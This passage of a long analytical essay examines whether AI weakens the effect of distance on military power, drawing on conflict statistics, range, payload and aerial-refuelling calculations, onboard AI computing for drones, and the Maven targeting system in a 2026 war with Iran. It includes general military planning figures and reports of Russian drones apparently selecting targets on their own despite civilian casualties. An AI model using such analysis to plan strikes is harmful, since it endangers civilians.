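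The first row of the table uses the measure that Halvard Buhaug and Nils Petter Gleditsch used in *The Death of Distance?* (2006), which also accounted for alliances, democracy and major-power status. They found that states 412 km apart were more than three times as likely to be in a dispute as states 15,835 km apart. They concluded that the death of distance had "probably been prematurely announced", a view Pickering quotes and shares.

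That verdict is sound for the period as a whole but less secure as a claim about the trend, because a single coefficient for 1946–1998 would still be negative if distance had stopped mattering in 1990. A researcher would have to estimate the gradient separately for early and late years, using the same measure, to show that it was holding steady.

### Why neighbours fight more

Wars can become less frequent with distance for reasons other than a loss of strength. Pickering sorts the explanations into three analogies from earlier writers: boxers can't fight unless they can reach each other, next-door neighbours quarrel more than people several houses apart, and a boil on your own neck worries you more than a famine in China. Only the boxer analogy corresponds to Boulding's gradient. The other two attribute the pattern to nearby states having more dealings with each other and taking more interest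 in what happens close to home.

Pickering's own coefficients suggest that limited reach is only part of the reason distance reduces conflict. When the distance between nearest points doubles, the odds of a dispute short of war fall by about 29 per cent, but the odds of a war fall by only 22 per cent. The other measures show the same pattern. If distance worked mainly by draining strength, the odds of war should fall more than the odds of a smaller dispute, because fighting a distant war takes far more strength than making a threat or firing on a patrol boat. Perhaps small disputes depend on constant contact, while a handful of great powers account for most of the distant wars.

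Other evidence points to contact and shared issues. The economist Solomon Polachek and colleagues found that proximity increases both conflict and cooperation between states, and that both effects are larger among pairs that don't trade. A loss of military strength would not explain why distant states cooperate less. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2010) found in *War and Relatedness* that populations with closer genetic ties are more prone to fight each other, even after controlling for geographic distance, trade and democracy. They argue that related populations share more issues to fight over. Related populations also tend to live near each other, so a study that omits relatedness will attribute some of its effect to distance.

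Together, these results mean that the 27 per cent drop per 1,000 km reflects both the loss of military strength over distance and the fact that distant states have less to fight about. Neither result implies that the strength gradient is flat. AI could flatten that gradient considerably and still leave most of the drop in place, because cheap long-range drones would not give distant states such as Bolivia and Mongolia a reason to fight.

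Power complicates matters further. Hegre (2008), in *Gravitating toward War*, borrowed the idea of gravity, in which the pull between two bodies grows with their size and shrinks with the distance between them. He argued that size and distance together are more strongly related to conflict than anything else that studies of pairs of states have identified. In the simplest version the risk of conflict is proportional to

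(size of A × size of B) / distance

so doubling A's size has exactly the same effect as halving the distance. Hegre also found that when one country alone becomes more powerful, the risk of conflict rises. If AI made a state much stronger at home, it could therefore get into more distant disputes with its gradient unchanged.

### Sending forces and winning with them

Data on where states send their forces bear more directly on Boulding's idea than counts of wars do. In *Going the Distance*, Markowitz and Fariss (2013) analysed trends across the international system from 1870 to 1936 and every militarized dispute between states from 1870 to 2000. They found that states send forces further and more often as projecting power gets cheaper or as they become wealthy enough to pay for it.

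This is the closest historical parallel to the claim about AI, and it supports the first half of that claim, that states will use a cheaper way of crossing distance. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because projection became cheaper as states grew wealthier over most of those 130 years. Cheaper projection affects the gradient, while greater wealth affects home strength. A fall in the fixed cost of a deployment would also send more forces abroad, as in Adamson and Kimbrough's experiment.

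Sending forces also does not guarantee victory. Hulme and Gartzke wrote bluntly in 19FortyFive that America loses when it fights far from home. The statistical study behind that article, their *The Tyranny of Distance*, began from the impression that American military performance had declined, and it confirmed that outcomes had become worse. The usual explanation is that the United States has fought more civil wars and insurgencies since 1945, but the decline remained when they excluded conflicts within states. The best predictor of how a conflict turned out was its distance from the United States.

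Distance and time are hard to separate because the decline and the move to more distant wars happened together. Anything else that changed over the same years, such as American war aims or the kind of opponent, could produce the same correlation. "Best predictor" is also a ranking among the study's variables, not an estimate of how many victories are lost per 1,000 km, which is needed to compare the gradient before and after AI.

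Hulme and Gartzke attribute only part of the effect to strength, and the rest to the information and interest gradients. In 19FortyFive, they also suggest that the United States' technical ability to project power often exceeds its interest and information, and can make the lack of both worse. If so, AI that delivered more force to distant places might get the United States into more wars that it doesn't understand or care about enough to win.

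### States choose their distant wars

Hulme and Gartzke are suggesting a selection effect, which is the most serious problem in all this research. Researchers observe only the distant wars that states decided to fight, and states don't pick them at random.

Weak states are mostly missing from the record of distant wars. Entropic Thoughts notes that very powerful countries can and do fight far from home, while most others can expect to lose more than they gain by doing so. An average over the distant wars that happened therefore reflects great powers, and makes distance look easier to overcome than it is for a typical state.

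States also choose whether to acquire long-range forces. In separate work, Markowitz and colleagues measured these forces by the tonnage of each country's navy. They found that states invest in long-range forces when they face a competitive environment, which depends on where other states are, how rich they are and how far their interests conflict. A state with powerful rivals overseas will thus tend to have both a large navy and many distant disputes, even if the navy did not cause the disputes. The same will apply to AI, since the first states to buy long-range autonomous weapons will probably be those that already expect a distant fight.

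Selection can even reverse the apparent effect of a new technology. Suppose a state could intervene in six distant disputes, with chances of success of 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 per cent. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. If an intervention costs 75, the state enters only the first two disputes and wins 85 per cent of the time on average. Now suppose AI raises every chance by 5 points and cuts the cost to 50. The state enters the first five disputes, and its average success rate falls to 75 per cent even though its chance of winning each one has risen.

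Something like this could explain the American decline. If ships, aircraft and bases made distant intervention easier, the United States may have taken on wars it would once have avoided. A poor record at long range would then be compatible with a flatter gradient. Hulme and Gartzke's result can't rule this out, because the wars the United States declined to fight have no outcomes to include in the data.

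Data on wars also omit successful threats. If outmatched defenders give in without a fight, as Buhaug assumes, coercion that always worked would produce no wars. If AI made distant coercion much easier, the number of distant wars might rise because attackers tried more often, or fall because defenders gave in sooner. A researcher could not tell from the number of wars alone which had happened, or whether the gradient had changed.

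### Where the fighting happens

Some researchers avoid part of this problem by studying where states fight as well as whether they do, because relative power changes from place to place. *Power, Parity, and Place* finds the gradient missing from the debate about whether disputes are more likely between equals or between a strong state and a weak one.

The two-state example shows how leaving out the gradient can mislead. A dataset that records one ratio for the pair lists A and B as unequal, at 100 to 60. But the ratio is 3 to 1 in A's favour halfway between them, and they are equal 7,500 km from A. The dataset would count a war fought at that point of equality as one between unequal states, although neither had an advantage there.

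Buhaug applied the same reasoning to civil wars, treating the capital as the government's base. A strong government should be able to suppress rebels near the capital, so rebellions against it should start further away. He tested this prediction with data on where each conflict began and several measures of state and rebel strength. One advantage of this approach is that governments can't choose where a civil war starts. The results still need careful interpretation, because powerful governments often rule large countries, where wars have more room to start far from the capital. Rebels may also start fighting where they live, whatever the government's reach.

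The locations of clashes could also help researchers distinguish a flatter gradient from greater home strength, provided they compare more than one pair of states. Suppose A has two rivals, one 4,000 km away and one 10,000 km away. All three states have a home strength of 100 and a gradient of 8 per 1,000 km, so A and each rival are equally strong at the halfway point between them. If A's home strength rises by 20, the point of equality moves 1,250 km outward against both rivals. If A's gradient halves instead, the point moves about 670 km against the near rival and 1,670 km against the far one. If A's clashes shifted outward most against its most distant rivals while the rivals' own forces stayed the same, that would be evidence of flattening, because extra home strength could not easily produce the same pattern.

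### What flattening would look like in future data

The studies above say almost nothing directly about AI, because their wars came too early. Pickering's disputes stop in 1998 and his wars in 2001, and Markowitz and Fariss's data end in 2000. A test of AI needs new data, and a relatively simple equation shows what to look for:

success = a + b·distance + c·AI + f·(AI × distance)

Success could be the probability that an attempt at coercion gets what the attacker wanted. The coefficient b is the gradient without AI and should be negative. The coefficient c is what AI adds to strength at home, where distance is zero. If AI flattens the gradient, f is positive, and success falls less steeply with distance for states that use AI. A large c with f at zero would mean that AI had made states stronger by the same amount at every distance.

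Researchers conducting such a study would have to measure distance from the place where the attack started, or f would reflect the use of forward bases and smuggled drones. They would also need to include threats that ended without fighting and, as far as possible, crises in which a state considered intervening but stayed out. The equation needs separate terms for the defender's AI, because if f is positive only against defenders without AI, the advantage may be as temporary as Webb expected. To separate a state's interest in a dispute from its strength, researchers should compare similar disputes, such as the same state's disputes over shipping before and after it adopted AI.

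Wars are too rare for statistics to show quickly whether AI has weakened the effect of distance. Pickering's data contain 294 war pair-years over 56 years, or about five a year. At that rate, a decade of AI-assisted warfare would supply around 50, and the standard error on the estimated drop in the odds of war per 1,000 km would be more than twice as large as his. A rough calculation from his standard error suggests that the coefficient on distance would have to shrink by more than a third before a researcher could distinguish the change from chance at the usual 95 per cent level. Even that is optimistic, because a five-year war counts five times but does not supply five independent pieces of evidence.

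Small coding decisions can also matter when distant wars are so few. Pickering notes that the 1982 Falklands War between Britain and Argentina caused between 910 and 950 battle deaths. The standard list of wars requires 1,000, so applying its rules strictly would exclude one of the best-known long-distance wars of the period. Campaigns that use drones in place of pilots and soldiers may fall below the threshold more often. Unless researchers count them some other way, the data could omit the distant conflicts that AI changes most.

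## Calculations of range, payload, fuel and supply

War records reflect both a state's ability to fight far away and its reasons for doing so, which makes the two hard to separate. Engineering calculations avoid that problem because fuel consumption, flying time and cargo capacity follow known formulas whatever the war is about. They also show which constraints of distance AI can ease, such as the need for human pilots and planners, and which it can't, such as the amount of energy in a kilogram of kerosene.

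### Fuel and payload

The Breguet range equation gives the distance R that an aircraft can fly on the fuel it carries:

R = E × η × (L/D) × ln(m₀ / m₁)

E measures the energy in the fuel as the height to which that energy could lift the fuel's own weight, about 4,400 km for kerosene. The engine and propeller turn a share η of the energy into useful work. L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and m₀ and m₁ are the aircraft's mass at take-off and at landing. The same equation gives the share of take-off mass that the aircraft burns on the way:

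share burned = 1 − e^(−R/k), where k = E × η × (L/D)

An aircraft that burns fuel equal to 30 per cent of its take-off mass over 2,000 km has a k of about 5,600 km. A cheap propeller drone with an efficiency of 20 per cent and a lift-to-drag ratio of a little over 6 would have about the same k. Over the next 2,000 km, the aircraft burns 30 per cent of its remaining mass, bringing the total to 51 per cent of its take-off mass. By 10,000 km, the range Ukraine plans for one of its drones, it has burned about 83 per cent. The airframe, engine, electronics and warhead would have to fit within the remaining 17 per cent.

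A much better aircraft, with an efficiency of 40 per cent and a lift-to-drag ratio of 18, burns only 27 per cent of its take-off weight as fuel over the same 10,000 km. Engineers can therefore flatten this curve a great deal. AI may help them design the engines and wings, but somebody still has to pay for the aircraft and build it.

Distance affects payload more severely than fuel. Suppose the cheap drone weighs 500 kg at take-off and its airframe and engine weigh 225 kg. It can carry 125 kg of warhead and electronics over 2,000 km, 68 kg over 3,000 km, 20 kg over 4,000 km and nothing at about 4,500 km. If the drone had to return, these distances would include the flight back, so its reach would halve. One-way attack drones gain that reach by not returning, which doesn't require AI.

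Software can increase the payload by choosing a better route. If it found winds and short cuts that reduced the effective distance by 5 per cent, the payload would rise by about 6 kg over 2,000 km and 9 kg over 4,000 km. The gain is larger at the longer distance, so it flattens the gradient, but only slightly. Better aim could matter more, because a 20 kg charge that hits a transformer may do more harm than a 125 kg charge that lands in a nearby car park.

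### Time on station

An aircraft that has to watch a place, or wait for a target to appear, spends part of its endurance getting there and back:

time on station = endurance − 2 × distance / speed

For a drone that can fly for 24 hours at 300 km/h, the results are:

| Distance from base, km | Hours in transit | Hours on station | Aircraft in the air for continuous cover | Aircraft needed with 6 hours on the ground between flights |
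|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.3 | 20.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1,500 | 10 | 14 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 3,000 | 20 | 4 | 6 | 7.5 |

The number of aircraft needed is the endurance divided by the time on station, so it rises slowly with distance at first and then steeply. At 3,600 km the drone would have to turn round as soon as it arrived, and no number of aircraft could provide cover. Moving the base from 3,000 to 1,500 km away cuts the number of aircraft in the air from 6 to 1.7. Keeping the base at 3,000 km and doubling the endurance to 48 hours has the same effect.

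Software pilots don't change these ratios, but they can reduce the number of people needed. If every drone in the air needs a human pilot, continuous cover at 3,000 km requires six pilots at any moment, five of them flying drones to or from the station. If software flies the transit and a person takes over on station, only one pilot is needed at a time, whatever the distance.

How much this flattens the gradient depends on the pilots' share of the cost and on which hours the software flies. Suppose an hour of flight costs $3,000 for the aircraft and $500 for the pilot. A million dollars then buys 246 hours of cover at 500 km and 48 hours at 3,000 km. If software flies only the transit, the same money buys 5 more hours at 500 km and 6 more at 3,000 km, which flattens the gradient very slightly. If software also replaces the pilot on station, the gain over fully piloted flights is 41 hours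 at 500 km and 8 hours at 3,000 km. Full automation therefore buys the most cover at both distances, but it adds much more near base.

Crewed fighters have much less endurance, so it takes more of them to keep one on patrol. *Resilient Aerial Refueling* (Walton, 2022), a Hudson Institute briefing, estimates that the number of F-35A fighters the United States needs to keep one on patrol rises above two and then above four as their airfield gets further away. The number also rises if the tankers that refuel them have to stay further back from the enemy.

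### Tankers in the Pacific

Aerial refuelling lets an aircraft take on fuel in flight instead of carrying it all from take-off, but the tankers also burn fuel flying to meet it. The US Air Force's *Air Mobility Planning Factors* (2018), a manual for rough estimates, lists how much fuel each type of tanker can deliver at different distances. A KC-46A that takes off with 94 tonnes of fuel can deliver 74 tonnes at 930 km from base, 53 tonnes at 2,800 km and 32 tonnes at 4,600 km. Each kilogram delivered therefore takes about 1.3 kg of take-off fuel at 930 km and 2.9 kg at 4,600 km.

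Distances in the Pacific make American bombers dependent on refuelling. In *Fueling a Superpower*, the American tanker pilot Caleb Egli looks at bases beyond the reach of most Chinese missiles. Taiwan is about 6,400 km from Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean, 8,200 km from Hawaii and 10,400 km from Travis Air Force Base in California. No American bomber can fly from Hawaii to Taiwan and back without refuelling. In theory, a B-52 could just make the round trip from Diego Garcia, but the direct route passes over several countries and the Chinese island of Hainan.

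Egli also describes a strike he helped to plan, in which two B-2 bombers flew from Missouri to attack Islamic State camps in Libya. The round trip lasted 34 hours and required 15 tankers. Replacing the four bomber pilots with software would not have reduced the number of tankers. Fighters also need more tankers the farther they fly. The Air Force roughly estimates that six F-22s need one tanker to fly 1,850 km and eight to fly 11,100 km.

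Walton estimates that the tankers the United States can expect to operate from Pacific airfields in 2031 could deliver about 3,600 tonnes of fuel a day at 2,800 km from their bases, and half that, about 1,800 tonnes, at 4,600 km. Walton proposes more parking space, fuel storage and distribution equipment, which would raise both figures by a little over 60 per cent. This would add about 2,300 tonnes a day at the shorter distance and 1,100 at the longer one, so it would greatly increase strength but not flatten the gradient.

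Better planning software would also add less fuel at longer distances. In its worked examples, the US Air Force assumes that receiving aircraft take only 85 per cent of the fuel a tanker has available. Perfect planning would recover the other 15 per cent and raise deliveries by about 18 per cent at every distance. For a KC-46A, that is 11 more tonnes at 930 km but only 5 more at 4,600 km. Moving the same tanker's base from 4,600 to 2,800 km away would add about 18 tonnes, even if receivers still took only 85 per cent of the available fuel.

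AI could help more by removing crew limits. In the manual's formulas, a tanker needs 6 hours on the ground between flights, while a crew needs 17 hours of rest and can fly at most 150 hours a month. Suppose a unit has two crews for each aircraft. On four-hour flights, the crews can fly nearly as often as the aircraft can, so software pilots would add only 5 per cent more flights. On ten-hour flights, the monthly limit allows the crews one flight a day, while the aircraft could make one and a half, so software pilots would add 50 per cent. For the KC-46A, that is roughly 8 extra tonnes of fuel per aircraft each day on the four-hour flights and 22 on the ten-hour flights. Because the gain is larger on longer flights, software pilots would flatten the gradient, and they would do so entirely by replacing crew labour.

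This advantage would probably last only for a short surge. A tanker making ten-hour flights at that pace would be in the air 15 hours a day, with no allowance for breakdowns. If it averaged 7 hours a day, two crews would be enough at any distance and software pilots would add no flights. *Aerial Refueling Tankers* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, suggests that the aircraft are a constraint. In March 2026 the fleet had 373 KC-135s, a type that entered service in 1957, and 103 KC-46As. It missed the Air Force's availability standards every year from fiscal 2019 to fiscal 2025.

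Egli estimates that only about 282 of 466 tankers would be available for operations worldwide, with the rest in training, major maintenance, homeland defence or need of repair. An earlier military study of the forces needed in 2016 found that some combinations of crises would require up to 567. Shephard's *USAF tanker force nearly 200 aircraft short for conflict with China* reports a similar figure, 580, from the Heritage Foundation analyst John Venable. The Air Force plans to buy 75 more KC-46s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the 2027 Budget Will Change the Air Force Tanker Fleet*. Nobody in this debate proposes closing the gap with software, though estimates of its size depend on the war each analyst assumes.

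Airfields may be a tighter limit than the aircraft. The Hudson Institute ranks them first, because only a dozen or so in the Indo-Pacific have enough runway, parking space and fuel, and a host government likely to grant access. By Walton's figures, for example, 12 busy KC-46As on the island of Tinian would use 411,000 barrels of fuel in a month, so the 220,000 barrels of storage planned there would last 16 days. Tankers parked at such airfields are also vulnerable, as the damage to American tankers in 2026 showed.

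A full-scale war would need far more fuel. The Heritage Foundation's *Appendix H* uses a figure of 900,000 barrels of jet fuel a day for a conflict over Taiwan. Andersen Air Force Base on Guam, which holds the Air Force's largest reserve, stores about 1.57 million barrels, or less than two days' supply at that rate. The 3,600 tonnes a day that Walton's tankers could deliver in the air is only about 28,000 barrels. Nearly all the rest has to reach the bases by ship and pipeline, and AI can schedule those deliveries but can't increase the bases' storage capacity.

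### Ships and transport aircraft

The Air Force manual gives a worked example of an airlift from New York state to Kathmandu, Nepal, a route of about 14,700 km with three stops. Fifteen C-17 transport aircraft have to move 726 tonnes of relief supplies. The first aircraft arrives after about 27 hours, and the fleet completes the job in 3.8 days at 189 tonnes a day.

For larger loads, the advantage of speed soon disappears. Using the manual's figures, suppose each C-17 carries 41 tonnes and flies 12.5 hours a day. A single cargo ship carries 20,000 tonnes at 20 knots and takes two days to load and two to unload:

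| | 5,000 km | 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes per day delivered by 15 C-17s | 575 | 290 |
| Days for 15 C-17s to deliver 20,000 tonnes | 35 | 70 |
| Days for one ship to deliver 20,000 tonnes | 10 | 15 |

Doubling the distance adds five weeks to the airlift and less than one week to the voyage. To match the ship at 10,000 km, the Air Force would need about 69 C-17s, more than a third of the 188 in its planned fleet. The airlift could still be worthwhile for the first few hundred tonnes, especially if they are air-defence missiles that the defenders need on the first day.

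Long flights reduce the payload as well as the number of trips. The largest American transport aircraft, the C-5M, can carry 127 tonnes over 2,800 km but only 61 tonnes over 9,300 km. It can carry more if it stops to refuel, but then another country has to lend it an airfield, so the gain comes from a form of forward basing.

AI could speed up the work at each end of the route by planning loads, parking and unloading. In the Kathmandu example, the airport has room for only one large aircraft at a time, but it can handle 256 tonnes a day and the fleet can bring only 189, so the airport's capacity does not limit deliveries. Faster ground work would still shorten each trip. If software cut all ground times by a fifth, each aircraft's round trip would fall from 60.4 to 56.4 hours, and it could make at most 7 per cent more trips.

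If the journey were half as long, the aircraft could bring 379 tonnes a day and the airport would become the bottleneck. The same software would then raise the airport's capacity from 256 to 320 tonnes a day, a gain of 25 per cent. Software that improves airfields could steepen the gradient, because nearby operations are more likely to saturate an airfield than distant ones. Wohlstetter thought the worst bottlenecks lay inside the theatre. Where he was right, better cargo handling at the destination could help even a very distant force, provided it had enough ships and aircraft to use the port or airfield to capacity.

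### Computing on board and at a distance

AI is most likely to flatten the gradient where radio links fail. A ground station needs a clear line to its drone, and a drone at 3,000 metres drops below the horizon at about 225 km. Beyond that, its operators need a satellite, a relay aircraft or a chain of ground stations, and an enemy can jam or attack any of them. If AI lets the drone operate without the link, it removes a burden that is much greater at 1,000 km than at 50 km.

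A drone that operates without a data link has to carry the computer that runs its AI. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, reports that the most capable AI models need more computing power than most drones can carry. A drone that uses one therefore has to exchange data with a computer elsewhere, over a link that an enemy can jam. Smaller models can run on the drone and keep working when the link fails, but they can handle fewer tasks. GovAI also finds the large general-purpose models too slow for many fast-paced drone tasks and not yet reliable in changing conditions.

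Memory is one reason large models don't fit on the compact computers available near the drone, which usually have 8–16 GB. A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) takes up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. According to *CoDrone* (2025), common models that handle both images and language need at least 20 GB to run. Models with 1–3 billion parameters fit, but they are significantly worse at relating images to language.

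Engineers can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte each, the 7 billion parameters take up 3.5 GB. The model loses some accuracy, and *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) describes stable flight control under heavy compression as an unsolved problem.

The alternative, remote computing, adds delay. A signal's round trip through a geostationary satellite takes about half a second, during which a drone flying at 300 km/h covers 40 metres. Transmitting and processing the image take extra time. Even so, the survey *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) finds that large models are so demanding that engineers often have to leave the heavy processing to computers on the ground.

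*Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (2026) measured the performance of three arrangements: all processing on a remote server, all processing on the drone, or image processing on the drone and language processing on the server. Which was best depended on the link's bandwidth, the image resolution and the drone's onboard resources. An enemy may force a distant drone to do all its processing on board by jamming the link.

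The onboard computer also takes up weight that could be used for fuel. In the 500 kg example, a computer and power supply weighing 5 kg would take 4 per cent of the payload at 2,000 km and 25 per cent at 4,000 km. GovAI therefore expects sophisticated autonomy to appear first on remote computers and on small numbers of large, expensive aircraft, while cheap mass-produced drones get more limited software. It estimates that models as capable as today's best will take at least one to three years to fit on most drones. This estimate covers only when drones could carry such models, which would also have to become faster and better at the job.

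Some attacks don't need such a capable model. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that Ukrainian specialists examined captured Russian V2U drones and found no equipment for an operator to control them, but enough onboard computing to recognize objects and make decisions. The drones appeared to choose their own targets, and Russia kept using them despite civilian casualties. A refinery 1,500 km away is in some ways an easier target for a small model, because it doesn't move and the attacker can store pictures of it in advance. The limits on onboard computing matter most for targets that move or that a drone could easily confuse with civilian objects.

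Full autonomy is still a goal for Ukraine. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the country has made significant progress in partial autonomy, mainly in the air, and describes human oversight as critical when a weapon engages a target. According to an article on War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, Ukraine has received hundreds of thousands of drones but has struggled to find enough skilled pilots. Many of these drones are small, short-range aircraft, so software that replaced their pilots would add strength mostly near the front. GovAI advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots for the foreseeable future.

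### Results in military logistics

Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings and statistics to forecast which parts will fail, so that mechanics can replace them in time. It could save the US Department of Defense a lot of money, since the department spends about $90 billion a year on maintaining weapons. The department issued its first policy on the subject in 2002. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) found that the armed services had started pilot programmes but still did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts.

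Officials told GAO that predictive maintenance had, among other encouraging examples, caught faults in Apache helicopters and F/A-18 fighters that might have caused accidents. But the examples came from limited experience, and the services generally had no metrics for judging the results. A part that mechanics replace early might have lasted for years, so a list of caught faults can't show how many failures the forecasts prevented or how many good parts mechanics replaced unnecessarily.

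Seven of GAO's 16 recommendations were still open in January 2026, and six of those concern setting metrics or monitoring results. The Navy has made the most progress for its own ships and aircraft. It now tracks maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures, and it introduced annual reporting in April 2025. The Army expects it may develop its metrics in 2027. Jake Steckler (2026), a GovAI researcher writing for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage the military from adopting AI and endanger soldiers. Such cuts would also make results like these even harder to obtain.

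The tanker fleet missed its availability standards, and the share of aircraft able to perform all their missions fell for both types of tanker between fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2025, according to GAO. Air Force officials cited shortages of critical parts and skilled mechanics. Predicting that a pump will fail is much less useful when there is no spare pump. The fleet might have done worse without predictive maintenance, so these figures can't show whether it helped, but they provide no evidence that data analysis has overcome the shortages.

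If the forecasts worked, most of the benefit would be extra strength at home. Egli's estimate assumes that about 71 per cent of the tankers left after training and other duties can fly. Raising that to 80 per cent would add about 36 aircraft, each of which would deliver less fuel the further it flew. A smaller part of the benefit could grow with distance, because a breakdown abroad takes longer to fix. Suppose a failed part grounds an aircraft for one day at home and four days at a remote airfield, where the spare has to arrive by air. Preventing half of these failures would save half a day per expected failure at home and two days abroad. To find out whether this happens, the services would have to record delays at home and abroad separately, because the average time between failures doesn't measure how long each delay lasts.

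Supply planning has a similar mixture of effects. Walton shows a whiteboard that American planners once used to schedule tankers in the Middle East, alongside Jigsaw, a software tool for the same work, and regards improvements in planning and communications as among the most cost-effective available. Software may also reduce the stock a distant force has to keep. A common formula for that reserve is

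reserve = 1.65 × daily forecasting error × √(days to resupply)

which covers demand about 95 per cent of the time. With an error of 100 tonnes a day, a force that waits 10 days for a ship needs a reserve of about 520 tonnes, and one that waits 15 days needs about 640. Halving the error saves 260 tonnes for the first force and 320 for the second. The distant force gains more, but only slightly, and in wartime an enemy attack on a port could easily cause a larger error than any forecast had allowed for.

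Uncrewed vehicles save labour, but their effect on the gradient depends on the vehicle. A cargo ship takes 11 days to travel 10,000 km at 20 knots, with or without a crew. The wages saved are roughly the same share of the cost on a short voyage as on a long one. A long voyage also gives machinery more time to fail with no engineer aboard, so an uncrewed ship would depend more heavily on the maintenance forecasts that the services have yet to evaluate properly.

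For aircraft, the fuel and payload calculations still apply. Airbus has demonstrated automatic refuelling from an A330 tanker to a Portuguese F-16, which replaces some of the boom operator's work but doesn't increase the fuel on board. Walton suggests that uncrewed aircraft could save fuel by replacing the fighters that tankers need as escorts near an enemy. Fighters such as the F-35A use a lot of the tanker's fuel, so fuel-efficient uncrewed escorts would leave much more for other aircraft. The saving would probably be greatest on long missions.

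Lorries offer a clearer case for flattening. Suppose a unit needs 100 tonnes a day, each lorry carries 10 tonnes at an average of 50 km/h, and a driver may work 10 hours a day. At a distance of 100 km, a fresh driver can take over at the depot, so the lorries can run day and night. At 1,000 km, a round trip takes 40 hours of driving, or four days for one driver, so the unit needs 40 lorries. About 17 self-driving lorries could do the same work if they stopped only briefly. A second driver in each cab would achieve much of the same reduction, but would put two people at risk in each lorry.

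A self-driving lorry still needs fuel, a passable road and protection from attack. One successful run over a long road shows that the lorry can make the trip, but a supply line needs lorries to make it every day while an enemy tries to stop them.

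## AI analysis of distant surveillance

A long-range missile is of little use to a state that doesn't know what to aim it at. The loss-of-information gradient therefore limits distant coercion separately from range and supply. Most of the recent evidence on whether AI flattens this gradient comes from the Maven Smart System, software that helped the US military choose targets in its 2026 war with Iran. Officials have said much more about Maven's speed than about its accuracy.

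### From sensor to target list

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Satellites created the same problem on a larger scale. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate from the imagery company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's pictures from its satellites. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

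Maven now covers every step from raw data to strike order. Palantir, the software company that built it, has also connected it to large language models, which summarize reports and look for patterns across thousands of detections. The table follows descriptions by CSIS, Klare in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) and Vision of Humanity (2026), and adds what each step still needs from outside the software.

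| Step | What the software does | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Brings the data feeds together | Satellites, drones and aircraft within sensor range, intercepted signals, agents |
| Detection | Labels objects in images and gives each label a confidence score | Recent images, and training examples that resemble the place |
| Fusion | Puts images, radar signals, intercepts and reports on one map | Correct records of what each site is used for |
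| Target list | Ranks candidates by importance | Knowledge of what the enemy values and who else is nearby |
| Choice of weapon | Suggests a unit, a munition and a line of attack | Aircraft and missiles within reach |
| Approval | Presents the options | An officer with time to question them |
| Damage assessment | Sorts reports and updates the list | New images, and often intercepts or agents |

Much of the gain comes from automating data collection. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting information and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the collecting instantly, the same staff could analyse about 33 times as much. But the increase would be the same whether they were watching a neighbouring country or one on the other side of the world, so on its own it doesn't flatten the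 gradient.

The shortage of analysts is a better reason to expect AI to flatten the gradient. A state assigns its analysts to the places it worries about most. Suppose they can check 90 per cent of the images of a well-watched region and 5 per cent of those of a neglected one. Software that scans every image would raise coverage by 10 percentage points in the first region and 95 in the second. So AI probably flattens the gradient for finding objects.

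Interpreting the objects is harder, and often still takes people with local access. RUSI's *Missing Intelligence* (2026) credits the opening strikes on Iran to information that the United States and Israel had laboriously collected from human and technical sources. The CIA had reportedly located Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the days before the war. Yet American human intelligence from southern Iran was thin, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). The southern town of Minab is only about 400 km from Al Dhafra, an air base in the United Arab Emirates that American forces use, while Tehran is about 1,300 km away. American knowledge of Iran depended more on where the United States had looked than on distance.

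### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign. He said that AI tools had cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reports that the number of targets the military can process in a day has risen from 100 to 5,000. This fiftyfold increase matches an account that CSIS takes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in which an anonymous official said that image recognition had made targeting ten times faster and language models had made it five times faster again.

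The United States never came close to striking 5,000 targets a day. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* gives the Pentagon's total as 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* (2026) puts the total for the first 100 hours at just under 2,000, so the pace then fell to roughly 300 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites an estimate of 300–500 a day three weeks into the war. If Maven could process 5,000 targets a day, the campaign used about 7 per cent of that capacity on average. In that case, aircraft, munitions or a shortage of worthwhile targets limited the pace, and producing target lists faster would have added very little.

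Some comparisons of Maven's performance with earlier wars come from its vendor, Palantir. International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War, Speeding 'Kill Chain'* reports a claim by the company's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, that AI let American forces do more than twice as much per day as in earlier operations, with far fewer analysts. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) quotes him describing the Iran war as the first large-scale combat operation "really driven" by AI.

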